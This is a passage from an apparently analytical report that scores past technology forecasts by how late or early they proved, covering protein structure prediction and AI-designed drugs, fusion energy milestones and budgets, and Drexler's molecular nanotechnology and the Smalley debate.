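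In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that he had also expected, but had not said in print in 2018, that scores above 90 for most targets would not come until the late 2020s. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was around 80. He wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

His published forecast, little more than a trend extrapolation, was the better of the two. The table extrapolates the best single team's score on hard targets in the same way. AlphaFold gained about 18 points in 2018, so the recent average gain AlQuraishi compared it with must have been about 10 points a round. He also judged the advance from 2014 to 2016 about as large as AlphaFold's, although it made few headlines.

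| Forecast made after | Assumed gain per round | Score implied for 2020 | First round at 87 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None, as in the flat decade | 40 | Never |
| 2016 | 10, the recent average | 60 | 2026 |
| 2016 | 18, the latest gain | 76 | 2022 |
| 2018 | 10, the earlier average | 68 | 2024 |
| 2018 | 18, the latest gain | 76 | 2022 |
| **Actual result** | | **87** | **2020** |

Every version of the extrapolation predicted slower progress than actually occurred. In 2016 the forecast depended almost entirely on how much past data the forecaster used, and there was little reason to trust a single good round after ten flat years. By 2018 scores had risen sharply in two consecutive rounds, and any reasonable extrapolation predicted a solution within about six years. Someone who knew no biology but had seen the scores could have made a more accurate forecast than most biologists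 apparently did.

The 2016 extrapolation also predicted the results of every team except DeepMind fairly well. At 10 points a round, it implied a score of 60 in 2020, and the second-best team scored about 62, roughly 25 points behind AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi noted that the next-best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be in 2022. But the trend couldn't show what a new competitor with exceptional skill in machine learning would do. It is less clear how much DeepMind's success owed to money. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought that the other teams together probably had far more people and computing power, but had split them among many competing groups.

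### Blue Gene and the folding process

IBM was the best-known earlier enthusiast. In December 1999 it announced a $100 million project to build a computer called Blue Gene in about five years. The machine would perform a quadrillion operations a second (one petaflop), and IBM wanted to use it to simulate how a protein folds. IBM expected that a single simulation might take a year.

In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, which was not a Blue Gene machine, became the first computer to pass a petaflop on the standard test. The arrival ratio is 1.8 (nine years instead of five). The Blue Gene line succeeded in other ways, and led the ranking of the world's fastest computers from late 2004. But D. E. Shaw Research made the more striking advance in folding, with a computer built specially to simulate molecules. By 2011 the company had simulated the folding of twelve small proteins, none longer than about 80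 amino acids.

IBM was trying to understand how proteins fold, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final structure. AlQuraishi thinks these are completely different problems. Once AlphaFold 2 had shown that a solution existed, he expected most of the remaining prediction tasks, such as working out how several proteins fit together, to be hard engineering rather than open science. His expectation has held up well so far. CASP found that accuracy on protein complexes almost doubled in the 2022 round, by one measure of how well the parts fit together. But he said the folding process might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

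### AI-designed drugs

AlphaFold 2 also led to promises about medicine. A protein's structure can help chemists find a molecule that sticks to it, but they still have to choose a protein that matters in the disease. The molecule then has to go through the same slow testing as drugs that start from a gene discovery.

Companies were already using other kinds of AI to design drugs. In January 2020 the British company Exscientia announced that a drug designed with AI was entering a human trial, which it called a first. Its chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, told the BBC that by the end of the decade all new drugs "could potentially" be created by AI. The table below leaves out this forecast because, worded that way, it can't be proved false. Exscientia's partner dropped the drug after the first trial.

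In January 2025 Hassabis, who also runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said the company would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. The company missed even this target for starting trials, and a year later he moved the date to the end of 2026.

Other companies have got further. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published results from a 71-patient trial of its AI-designed drug for a lung-scarring disease. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in late-stage trials of a psoriasis drug. It is debatable whether this drug counts as AI-designed, because its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation. At the start of 2026, regulators had not approved any drug generally agreed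 to be AI-designed.

In a 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues, drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the usual rate. About 40 percent succeeded in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, much the same as for other drugs. These results suggest that AI helps more with safety than with effectiveness, but only ten drugs had finished the second phase, so its success rate could easily change.

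| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1999 | Petaflop computer in about 5 years | 2008 (capability) | 1.8 | Wrong, too early |
| CASP organizers | 2008, recalled in 2021 | Atomic accuracy will need physics or something like it | Deep learning reached it in 2020 (capability) | None | Wrong |
| AlQuraishi | 2018 | About 85 on hard targets in 4 years, if the trend continues | 2020 (capability) | 0.5 | Right |
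| AlQuraishi | 2018, recalled in 2020 | Most targets above 90 no earlier than the late 2020s | 2020 (capability) | About 0.2 | Wrong, too late |
| Hassabis | 2025 | Isomorphic's AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025 | None by then (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |

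## Fusion energy

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most power plant designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this mixture reacts at the lowest temperature. That temperature is still more than 100 million degrees, at which the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons that no wall can hold. Tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped machines, hold the plasma with magnets. Laser machines crush a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that some of it fuses before it can fly apart.

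### Four milestones

People who forecast fusion have meant very different things by success.

| Milestone | What it takes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific gain | Fusion releases more energy than the machine delivers to the fuel or target | One laser facility, since 2022 |
| Facility gain | Fusion releases more energy than the whole facility uses | Not reached |
| Grid electricity | A plant sends more electricity to the grid than it takes | Not reached |
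| Competitive power | Utilities choose fusion plants over other kinds | Not reached |

The first three are capability milestones and the last is a deployment milestone. The gap between the first two can be very large. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, delivers about 2 megajoules of light to its target but uses about 300 megajoules of electricity to produce it. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) estimated that practical power would probably need a scientific gain of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers.

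Even a plant that produced plenty of electricity could fail commercially. In 1994, the American utilities' research institute asked a panel what buyers would want from a fusion plant, according to *Fusion Research* in Issues in Science and Technology. The panel's criteria were economics, public acceptance and simple regulation.

### The triple product

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a plasma must meet to produce net power, in a report that stayed secret until 1957. They depend on the number of fuel nuclei per cubic meter (*n*), the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (*T*, where 1 keV is about 12 million degrees), and the energy confinement time (*τ*), which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it.

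In an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, the fusion power per cubic meter is ¼*n*²*RE*, where *R* measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and *E* is the energy of one reaction. Only a fifth of this energy heats the plasma, because neutrons carry the rest away. The plasma holds 3*nT* of heat per cubic meter and loses it at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*. If radiation is ignored, the plasma can stay hot without outside heating when

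(1/5) × ¼*n*²*RE* ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*

which rearranges to

*nTτ* ≥ 60*T*²/(*RE*)

*R* grows roughly as *T*² between about 10 and 20 keV, so the right-hand side barely changes and one threshold works for the whole range. The left-hand side is the triple product. A tokamak needs a triple product of about 10²¹ keV·s/m³ for a scientific gain of 1, and several times more for the plasma to stay hot without outside heating.

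The table gives some of the highest values tokamaks had reached by each date, compiled in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

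The triple product doubled about every 11 months from 1969 to 1978, and about every 3.4 years from 1978 to 1995. No tokamak has exceeded TFTR's triple product since. Extending the 1969 to 1976 trend would have predicted breakeven around 1984. For protein structures, the same method gave dates that were too late.

The triple product is a rough guide to gain, because extra density or confinement can't make up for the wrong temperature. TFTR set its triple product record at over 40 keV, which is hotter than ideal. JET reached a higher gain of about 0.7 in 1997 with a lower triple product. The MagLIF experiment has passed 10²¹, but at only 2.6 keV, which is far too cold for breakeven.

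Wurzel and Hsu report that people commonly blame the slowdown on cost. NIF cost $3.5 billion, and the cost of ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, has passed $25 billion. So the record has stayed flat since 1995 partly because some machines were never built. JET ran new campaigns in 2021 and 2023, but to test long pulses and prepare for ITER, not to set a record.

### Bhabha's two decades

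On 8 August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades." He argued that no known science ruled it out, although the technical problems were formidable. That is a good reason to think controlled fusion is possible, but it doesn't support any particular date.

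On a very loose reading, his forecast came true in 1958, when scientists at Los Alamos produced a small number of fusion reactions in a controlled hot plasma. But Scientific American reported at the time that he expected people to derive energy from fusion within 20 years, and TIME's *The Atomic Future* gave the date as 1975. The arrival ratio is 3.4 (67 years instead of 20) if scientific gain is enough, and already above 3.5 if he meant useful electricity.

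### The American plan of 1976

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran American fusion research before the Department of Energy existed. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) contains an unusually detailed conditional forecast. It sets out five levels of funding, called Logics, and estimates when each might lead to a demonstration reactor, a power plant that companies could use as a model for commercial ones.

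| Logic | Demonstration reactor | 1978 | 1982 | 1985 | 1990 | Total from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, level of effort | Perhaps never | | | | | |
| II, moderately expanding | 2005 | 303 | 403 | 415 | 613 | 16,238 |
| III, aggressive | 1998 | 410 | 755 | 686 | 746 | 15,514 |
| IV, accelerated | 1993 | 437 | 949 | 1,106 | 1,329 | 14,766 |
| V, maximum effective effort | 1990 | 650 | 2,016 | 1,146 | 985 | 20,129 |

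The budgets are in millions of 1978 dollars. Logic IV costs less in total than Logic II because the program would pay its staff for fewer years.

Under Logic III, its reference case, ERDA planned to rate the physics results from tokamaks in 1979. It expected a demonstration reactor by 1995 if the results were good and by 2005 if they were disappointing. The planners also wrote that funding was "finally decided by others."

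Logic III would have cost about $8.9 billion in 1978 dollars from 1978 to 1990, or $16 to $18 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990, the government had spent only about $11 billion in 1990 dollars since the program began in the 1950s. Logic II would have cost about as much from 1978 to 1990 alone.

The goal became less ambitious as funding fell. Office of Energy Research (1985) described fusion as "a future energy option," and the following year the department's advisory board, ERAB (1986), noted that the official plan did not explicitly include a prototype demonstration. By 1990, planners aimed for a demonstration in 2020, provided budgets rose to about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s. Instead, Congress gave the program 40 percent less than the department requested for 1996 and told it to expect level budgets at best, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion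 Energy Sciences Program*.

Defenders of fusion can therefore say that nobody tried the 1976 plan. They are right under this report's scoring rules, so the 1998 date counts as untested. Actual government funding was closest to Logic I, under which a practical system "might never be built."

But the government did pay for TFTR, the first large machine in the plan, so its record is some evidence of whether the plan would have worked with full funding. ERDA expected TFTR to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982, an arrival ratio of 1.3. Its scientists did not put tritium in it until 1993, and its gain peaked at about 0.3, short of the breakeven they had hoped for.

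The cost estimates also look far too low. Under Logic III, ERDA allowed $800 million for building an experimental reactor that would produce net electricity. ITER will not generate electricity at all, yet it has cost more than $25 billion, or roughly $6 billion in 1978 dollars. Some of this is due to the awkward way ITER's partners divide the work, and large projects of every kind tend to overrun. Still, a more than sevenfold gap suggests that Logic III would have run short of money even with full funding from Congress.

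The record of other countries also weakens the defense. ERDA put the American share of the world's fusion effort at about a third, and Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union were planning large tokamaks of their own, but none of them has built a demonstration reactor either.

People who want to know when fusion will arrive need a forecast that takes funding into account. Suppose a reader in 1976 had given ERDA's Logic III plan a 25 percent chance of steady funding for two decades, and a 40 percent chance of staying on schedule if it got the money. The chance of a demonstration reactor by 1998 by that route would have been 10 percent. ERDA stated the funding condition, so the fault lies mostly with anyone who repeated the date without it.

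The reply doesn't show that every skeptic was right. If a physicist had said in 1976 that tokamaks could never work, a budget cut would not be evidence for that claim. Funding also depends partly on the technology. Congress cut the program partly because oil had become cheap, but also because the proposed reactor was still far off and few utilities were asking for it.

### ITER's schedules

ITER's partners have announced a series of dates for its first plasma, the point at which the machine starts to run.

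| Announced | First plasma | Wait | Arrival ratio by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | At least 2.0 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years | Above 1.7 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | Above 1.1 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years | Open |

Between 2006 and 2024, ITER's planned start date moved back by 18 years, so the machine was as far from its planned start in 2024 as it had been in 2006. The comparison is slightly unfair, because ITER's managers now intend to start with a more complete machine and shorten the later stages. The date for full operation with deuterium and tritium has slipped less, from 2027 in the 2010 schedule to 2035 and then 2039.

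ITER's partners had committed to pay for it, so lack of funding is a weaker excuse than it was for the 1976 plan. Congress ordered the US out of the project in 1998, but the US rejoined in 2003, before the first of these schedules.

### Private companies

Private companies promised to move faster with smaller machines. In 2014 the arms company Lockheed Martin said it would have a prototype of a compact reactor in five years, but it has never shown one. In 2019 the head of TAE Technologies said commercialization would begin within five years. Helion said in 2021 that its next machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but the machine started running only at the end of that year. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and that deadline has not yet passed. These promises are among the best known and may not be representative.

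Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) has the most conventional design, a tokamak called SPARC. Its unusually strong superconducting magnets allow a smaller machine. CFS raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Wurzel and Hsu listed SPARC's projected results under 2025, then moved them to 2027 in their update. In late August 2026, CFS still expected to start SPARC "in coming months," according to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), published on the company's own site.

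Shankland's case for scientific gain is fairly strong. CFS designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short and still pass 1. Outside reviewers had worried mainly about the magnets, and CFS has now tested 13 of the main magnets with consistent results. This supports a forecast about the first milestone, but it is much weaker evidence that the company can build the power plant it has promised for the early 2030s.

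Other companies are at an earlier stage. Pacific Fusion aims for facility gain by about 2030 but only broke ground on its research campus in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency. The same month, Fuse announced a record for private firms of 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, according to Proctor (2026) in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*. Even if every neutron came from the most energetic reaction in common use, the shot would have released less than 4 joules of fusion energy, and NIF has produced about two million times as much.

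### Lidsky's reactor that nobody would want

Lawrence Lidsky was a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, associate director of its fusion center and editor of a fusion journal. ERDA had thanked him for his suggestions on the 1976 plan. In 1983 he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in *Technology Review*, arguing that even if the program succeeded, it would produce a reactor nobody would want.

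Lidsky objected to using deuterium and tritium as fuel, though he did not dispute that scientists could achieve scientific gain. The two release 80 percent of their energy as fast neutrons, which damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. Workers can't go inside to repair it, so a breakdown that would be minor elsewhere could close the plant for a long time. A fusion reactor would also have to be much larger than a fission reactor of the same power, and therefore more expensive. Lidsky wanted research on fuels that produce few neutrons.

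ERDA had listed some of the same drawbacks in 1976, but chose deuterium and tritium because every other fuel is much harder to burn. Fuels that produce fewer neutrons need higher temperatures and a much larger triple product, so Lidsky's alternative would probably have taken longer. Stacey, a fusion researcher, responded to Lidsky in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999). He also responded to a 1997 letter by William Parkins, James Krumhansl and Chauncey Starr, who thought engineering problems ruled out fusion power for the public in the 21st century.

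Robert Hirsch, who had started work on the 1976 plan, came to partly agree with Lidsky. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the tokamak approach had gone wrong, and judged it by what utilities would buy.

Lidsky's claim has held for more than 40 years, but no one has tested it directly because utilities have had no fusion plant to accept or reject. The lack of a plant after so long is some evidence for the claim, since a more attractive reactor might have drawn more funding. CFS and its investors are now betting billions of dollars that Lidsky was wrong, using the same fuel he criticized.

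### The skeptics who said NIF would not ignite

NIF's skeptics made a testable claim. Stephen Bodner, who had directed laser fusion research at the Naval Research Laboratory, argued from the 1990s that NIF's design was unlikely to ignite. Ignition at NIF usually means, by the National Academies' definition, that fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers, which is the same as scientific gain. NIF's lasers heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush the fuel capsule, and Bodner doubted that the X-rays would press evenly enough on all sides.

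He looked right for a long time. In 2006, Livermore began a campaign to reach ignition at its National Ignition Facility (NIF) by September 2012. By that date, its best shots had released only a few thousand joules of fusion energy, about a thousandth of the laser energy. A 2016 government review concluded that ignition was unlikely within one or two years and uncertain for the five years after that. It also questioned whether NIF would ever reach ignition in its existing form.

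Livermore's researchers continued with better capsules, a revised design and slightly more laser energy. In August 2021 a shot released about 70 percent as much energy as the laser delivered. Bodner said he was surprised and that the result was close enough to call a success. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. Wurzel and Hsu report that by May 2025 eight shots had exceeded a gain of 1, and that the best had reached 4.13, with a yield of about 8.6 megajoules.

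NIF achieved ignition ten years after its 2012 target. The skeptics who doubted that date were right, but those who doubted that NIF would ever ignite were wrong. The arrival ratio for Livermore's campaign is 2.7. NIF kept its budget after 2012 because its main purpose is nuclear weapons research. This makes it a useful comparison with the 1976 plan, since the funding continued and the researchers reached their goal.

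NIF's success does little to bring a power plant closer. Its best shot released energy equal to about 3 percent of the electricity the facility used, and a power plant would have to fire several times a second. Skeptics about grid power have therefore not been proved wrong so far, although nobody in the table below predicted grid power by a date that has already passed.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
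|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha | 1955 | Controlled fusion energy within 20 years | Scientific gain in 2022 (capability) | 3.4 | Wrong, too early |
| ERDA | 1976 | TFTR running by mid-1981 | December 1982 (capability) | 1.3 | Wrong, too early |
| ERDA | 1976 | Demonstration reactor by 1998, with Logic III funding | Not funded; none by 2026 (capability) | Above 2.2 | Untested |
| Lidsky | 1983 | Utilities won't want deuterium-tritium reactors | None for sale by 2026 (deployment) | None | Open |
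| US planners | 1990 | Demonstration by 2020, with about $600 million a year | Not funded; none by 2026 (capability) | At least 1.2 | Untested |
| Bodner | From the 1990s | NIF's design won't ignite | Ignited in 2022 (capability) | 0 | Wrong, too late |
| Parkins, Krumhansl and Starr | 1997 | No fusion power for the public before 2101 | None by 2026 (deployment) | Above 0.2 | Open |
| Livermore | 2006 | Ignition by September 2012 | December 2022 (capability) | 2.7 | Wrong, too early |
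| ITER partners | 2006 | First plasma in 2016 | None by 2026 (capability) | At least 2.0 | Wrong, too early |
| ITER partners | 2010 | First plasma in 2019 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 1.7 | Wrong, too early |
| Lockheed Martin | 2014 | Prototype reactor in 5 years | None by 2026 (capability) | At least 2.4 | Wrong, too early |
| Government review | 2016 | Ignition at NIF unlikely within 2 years | December 2022 (capability) | 3 | Right |
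| ITER partners | 2016 | First plasma in 2025 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 1.1 | Wrong, too early |
| TAE | 2019 | Commercialization begins within 5 years | No plant for sale by 2026 (deployment) | At least 1.4 | Wrong, too early |
| CFS | 2021 | SPARC results in 2025 | Not running by August 2026 (capability) | Above 1.2 | Wrong, too early |
| Helion | 2021 | Net electricity in 2024 | None by then (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
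| Helion | 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 0.6 | Open |

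## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which programmable machines would build products by joining molecules at exactly chosen positions. Eric Drexler proposed it in 1981 and made it famous with a 1986 book. Nobody has built such a machine, so enthusiasts have missed many of the dates they predicted. Theக best-known skeptic made a forecast that no deadline can settle.

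### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) distinguished bulk technology, which handles atoms in huge numbers, from molecular technology, which would handle atoms and molecules individually. Bulk technology ranges from chipping flint to etching silicon. He cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, as proof that molecular technology could work. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order set by a strand of RNA, so it is already a programmable machine for building molecules.

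Drexler expected biochemists to design new proteins and use them as the motors and bearings of tiny robot arms. The arms would then help build better machines, leading to what he called an assembler. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes his definition of an assembler as a device able to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern." Drexler co-founded the institute to prepare people for the technology.

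In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler worked out the engineering of a desktop factory. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger ones would assemble the parts. The main attraction is speed. A moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery could produce far more.

One of Drexler's 1986 claims has held up well. Some biochemists had little hope of designing proteins soon, because they couldn't predict how natural ones fold. Drexler replied that an engineer can choose a chain that folds predictably, without understanding every chain in nature. David Baker's laboratory designed a protein with an entirely new shape in 2003, 17 years before AlphaFold 2.

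### One word for two technologies

Drexler called his idea nanotechnology, but other people soon used the word for almost anything with very small parts, including powders, coatings and computer chips. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) blamed scientists and engineers for much of the resulting confusion. Drexler renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing."

The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative mostly funded nanotechnology that did not involve molecular assemblers. *The long view of nanotechnology development* put the world market for products based on nanotechnology at about $250 billion in 2009. No assembler made any of these products, so their sales are not evidence about Drexler's forecasts. An enthusiast can still cite the figure to show that the nanotechnology revolution arrived, and a skeptic can cite it to show that the field flourished without assemblers.

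Chip-making adds to the confusion because transistors are also shrinking toward the size of atoms. Around 1991 Patrick Arnett of IBM said that if they kept shrinking at the same rate, they would reach the atomic scale in about 2020, according to a book chapter on the Foresight Institute website. In 2006 a National Research Council committee made a similar calculation and got about 2046. It started from lines 90 nanometers wide and assumed that the width would halve every five years. Eight halvings give 0.35 nanometers, about the spacing of silicon atoms. Even if chipmakers made circuits that small, they would still not have a machine for building other things.

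### Dates for an assembler

Drexler's own dates varied a lot. When the roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation*, he gave Drexler's estimate as under fifty years and agreed with it. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support biotechnology had received. Drexler said he could calculate how molecular machines would behave but not how fast a research program would advance. He then said that "fifteen years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications."

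The next year he told *Wired* that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015," according to Elon University's database of predictions. He expected devices that would let a million supercomputers of the time fit in a pocket. Even the world's fastest computer in 2015 was less powerful than a million copies of the fastest one from 1993, so he was wrong by a wide margin.

In 1994 Drexler gave two "conservative" figures for planning, according to the Foresight Institute: 20 years for people hoping for the benefits, and 10 for people worried that a competitor would get there first. This is sensible advice under uncertainty, but anyone who treated it as a forecast would have expected an assembler by 2014. He was apparently back to about fifty years in a talk that a listener summarized on the blog Idle Words (2003).

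Some people who took up his ideas were more confident. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, argued in 1999 that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010," and by default kill everyone.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small advocacy group, said in 2003 that molecular nanotechnology might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. If "almost certainly" meant 92 percent, about the average interpretation in surveys, the 2020 forecast gets a log score of −2.5, compared with −0.7 for a 50 percent forecast. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, pushed each date back by about five years. He also wrote that mainstream scientists had gone from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so," but named none of them.

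The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes a safer forecast from the group's research director, Chris Phoenix, who allowed three decades. Ray Kurzweil forecast in 2005 that advanced nanotechnology would most likely appear in 2025. The science historian James Burke said in 2013 that nearly everyone would own a "nano-fabricator" by 2042.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology, and he campaigned for government funding for the field.

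When Pescovitz interviewed Smalley in 1997 for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Smalley was already describing two problems with a robot that picks up single atoms. Its fingers need to be smaller than an atom, but they are made of atoms, so they are too fat. They are also too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. A problem of control underlay both. A reaction depends on perhaps 10 or 20 nearby atoms, each free to move in three directions, so a builder may have to control as many as 60 separate motions.

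In that interview, Smalley thought the control problem could be solved with a catalyst or an enzyme at the fingertip. "I think you can do it," he said. Asked how long it would take, he said there was no sensible way of telling. Four years later, in the subtitle of his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he answered the question of how soon people would see Drexler's tiny robots with "never."

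Drexler answered in an open letter, which began the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He said he had never proposed such fingers, and argued that an assembler could bring reactive molecules together without gripping every atom, as enzymes and ribosomes do. The other atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbors, so stickiness would help assembly.

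Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they do it in water. Living things build wood and bone this way, but they can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler what chemistry would replace the water-based kind. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machines would hold each molecule in position, away from everything except its intended partner, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different molecules or a different product.

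Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way the builder wants. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to make up "a very, very short list."

Drexler was right that a molecular assembler would not need "fingers" to control individual atoms, and Smalley more or less conceded this by turning to enzymes. But the ribosome shows only that a machine can build molecules from instructions in water and from a narrow range of parts, which is less than Drexler needed. The better question was whether a machine could do this without water and with many materials, and Drexler had only theory to offer. Smalley's argument, however, did not justify treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work. Drexler had quoted in his open letter Smalley's earlier remark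 that scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who say it is impossible are probably wrong.

### What the National Research Council concluded

Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules drift and stick together in the right arrangement without anyone placing them. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found it feasible for materials and simple devices, which companies were already making that way. But self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so almost every product with enough parts will contain an error.

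The committee then considered Drexler's more ambitious idea, which it found hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It accepted that his arguments used established science, but noted that showing a structure to be stable in a computer model doesn't show how to build it. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict such machines' eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency, and recommended funding experiments. It also reported that most scientists in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do. That is hard to reconcile with Treder's claim, two years later, of a growing consensus around 2030.

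They compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within about half a century of Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### What experimenters can do in 2026

Scientists at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have come closest to the dry chemistry that Smalley asked about. They include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, longtime advocates of Drexler's ideas. The team works in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, using a modified scanning tunneling microscope, which can image single atoms.

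The scientists scatter cage-shaped molecules over a silicon surface. Some of the molecules stand upright on three legs and hold up a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The object being built sits above them on a flat silicon chip. The scientists choose a molecule, remove its iodine with a voltage, line it up with the target and bring the two surfaces together until a bond forms, then pull them apart. If the bond between the carbon and the cage breaks first, the carbon pair stays on the chip.

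In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered a silicon chip with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms at each target. They placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They could also add a second pair on top of the first to make a four-atom chain. The hardest step, completing two such chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32 attempts. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

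On bare silicon the results were much less predictable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, left the carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom off the chip instead. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced a germanium atom in its cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts and never left its carbon behind. Whether a finger is too sticky therefore depends on how chemists design it.

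For the few reactions the team has tried, these experiments refute Smalley's statement that pushing molecules together will usually give the wrong reaction. He may still be right about the "very, very short list", because the experiments cover only a handful of reactions on silicon.

The team is also a long way from an assembler. Each molecule delivers one load, and then the scientists must find another. Even with a 93 percent success rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is less than one in a thousand. Drexler had forecast that an assembler would perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches. Nobody has used the method to build a moving part, let alone another machine.

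Researchers who work in water have made more complicated machines, though these build very little. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University made a DNA walker that passed three stations, each of which could either add a gold particle to it or not, giving eight possible products. In 2017 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecule with an arm that moved a reactant between two sites and could be programmed to produce any of four compounds. A Munich group built a DNA arm in 2018 that turns when an electric field changes. Baker's laboratory has designed proteins that act as enzymes and others that fit together as an axle and rotor. Drexler recommended roughly this route in 2003, to gain limited control first and more later. So far none of these devices can make its own parts.

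### Late or impossible

The timing of the forecasts should be judged separately from whether molecular nanotechnology is possible. Seven forecasts in the table below gave dates that have passed and did not depend on an untested condition, and all seven were too early. Several came from the same small circle, so they are not independent. Drexler's estimate of under fifty years, the first made of those in the table, runs to 2036 and is still open.

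No date can confirm Smalley's "never," so it stays open unless someone builds an assembler. The long wait counts in his favor, but how much depends on how long assemblers would be expected to take if they were possible. The missed dates are strong evidence against a short wait but weak evidence that assemblers are impossible. Suppose that in 1986 a reader thought assemblers were equally likely to be possible or impossible and, if possible, had the same chance of arriving each year, with a median wait of 20 years. After forty years without one, the reader should give "impossible" a probability of 80 percent. With a median wait of 100 years, the probability would be only 57 percent.

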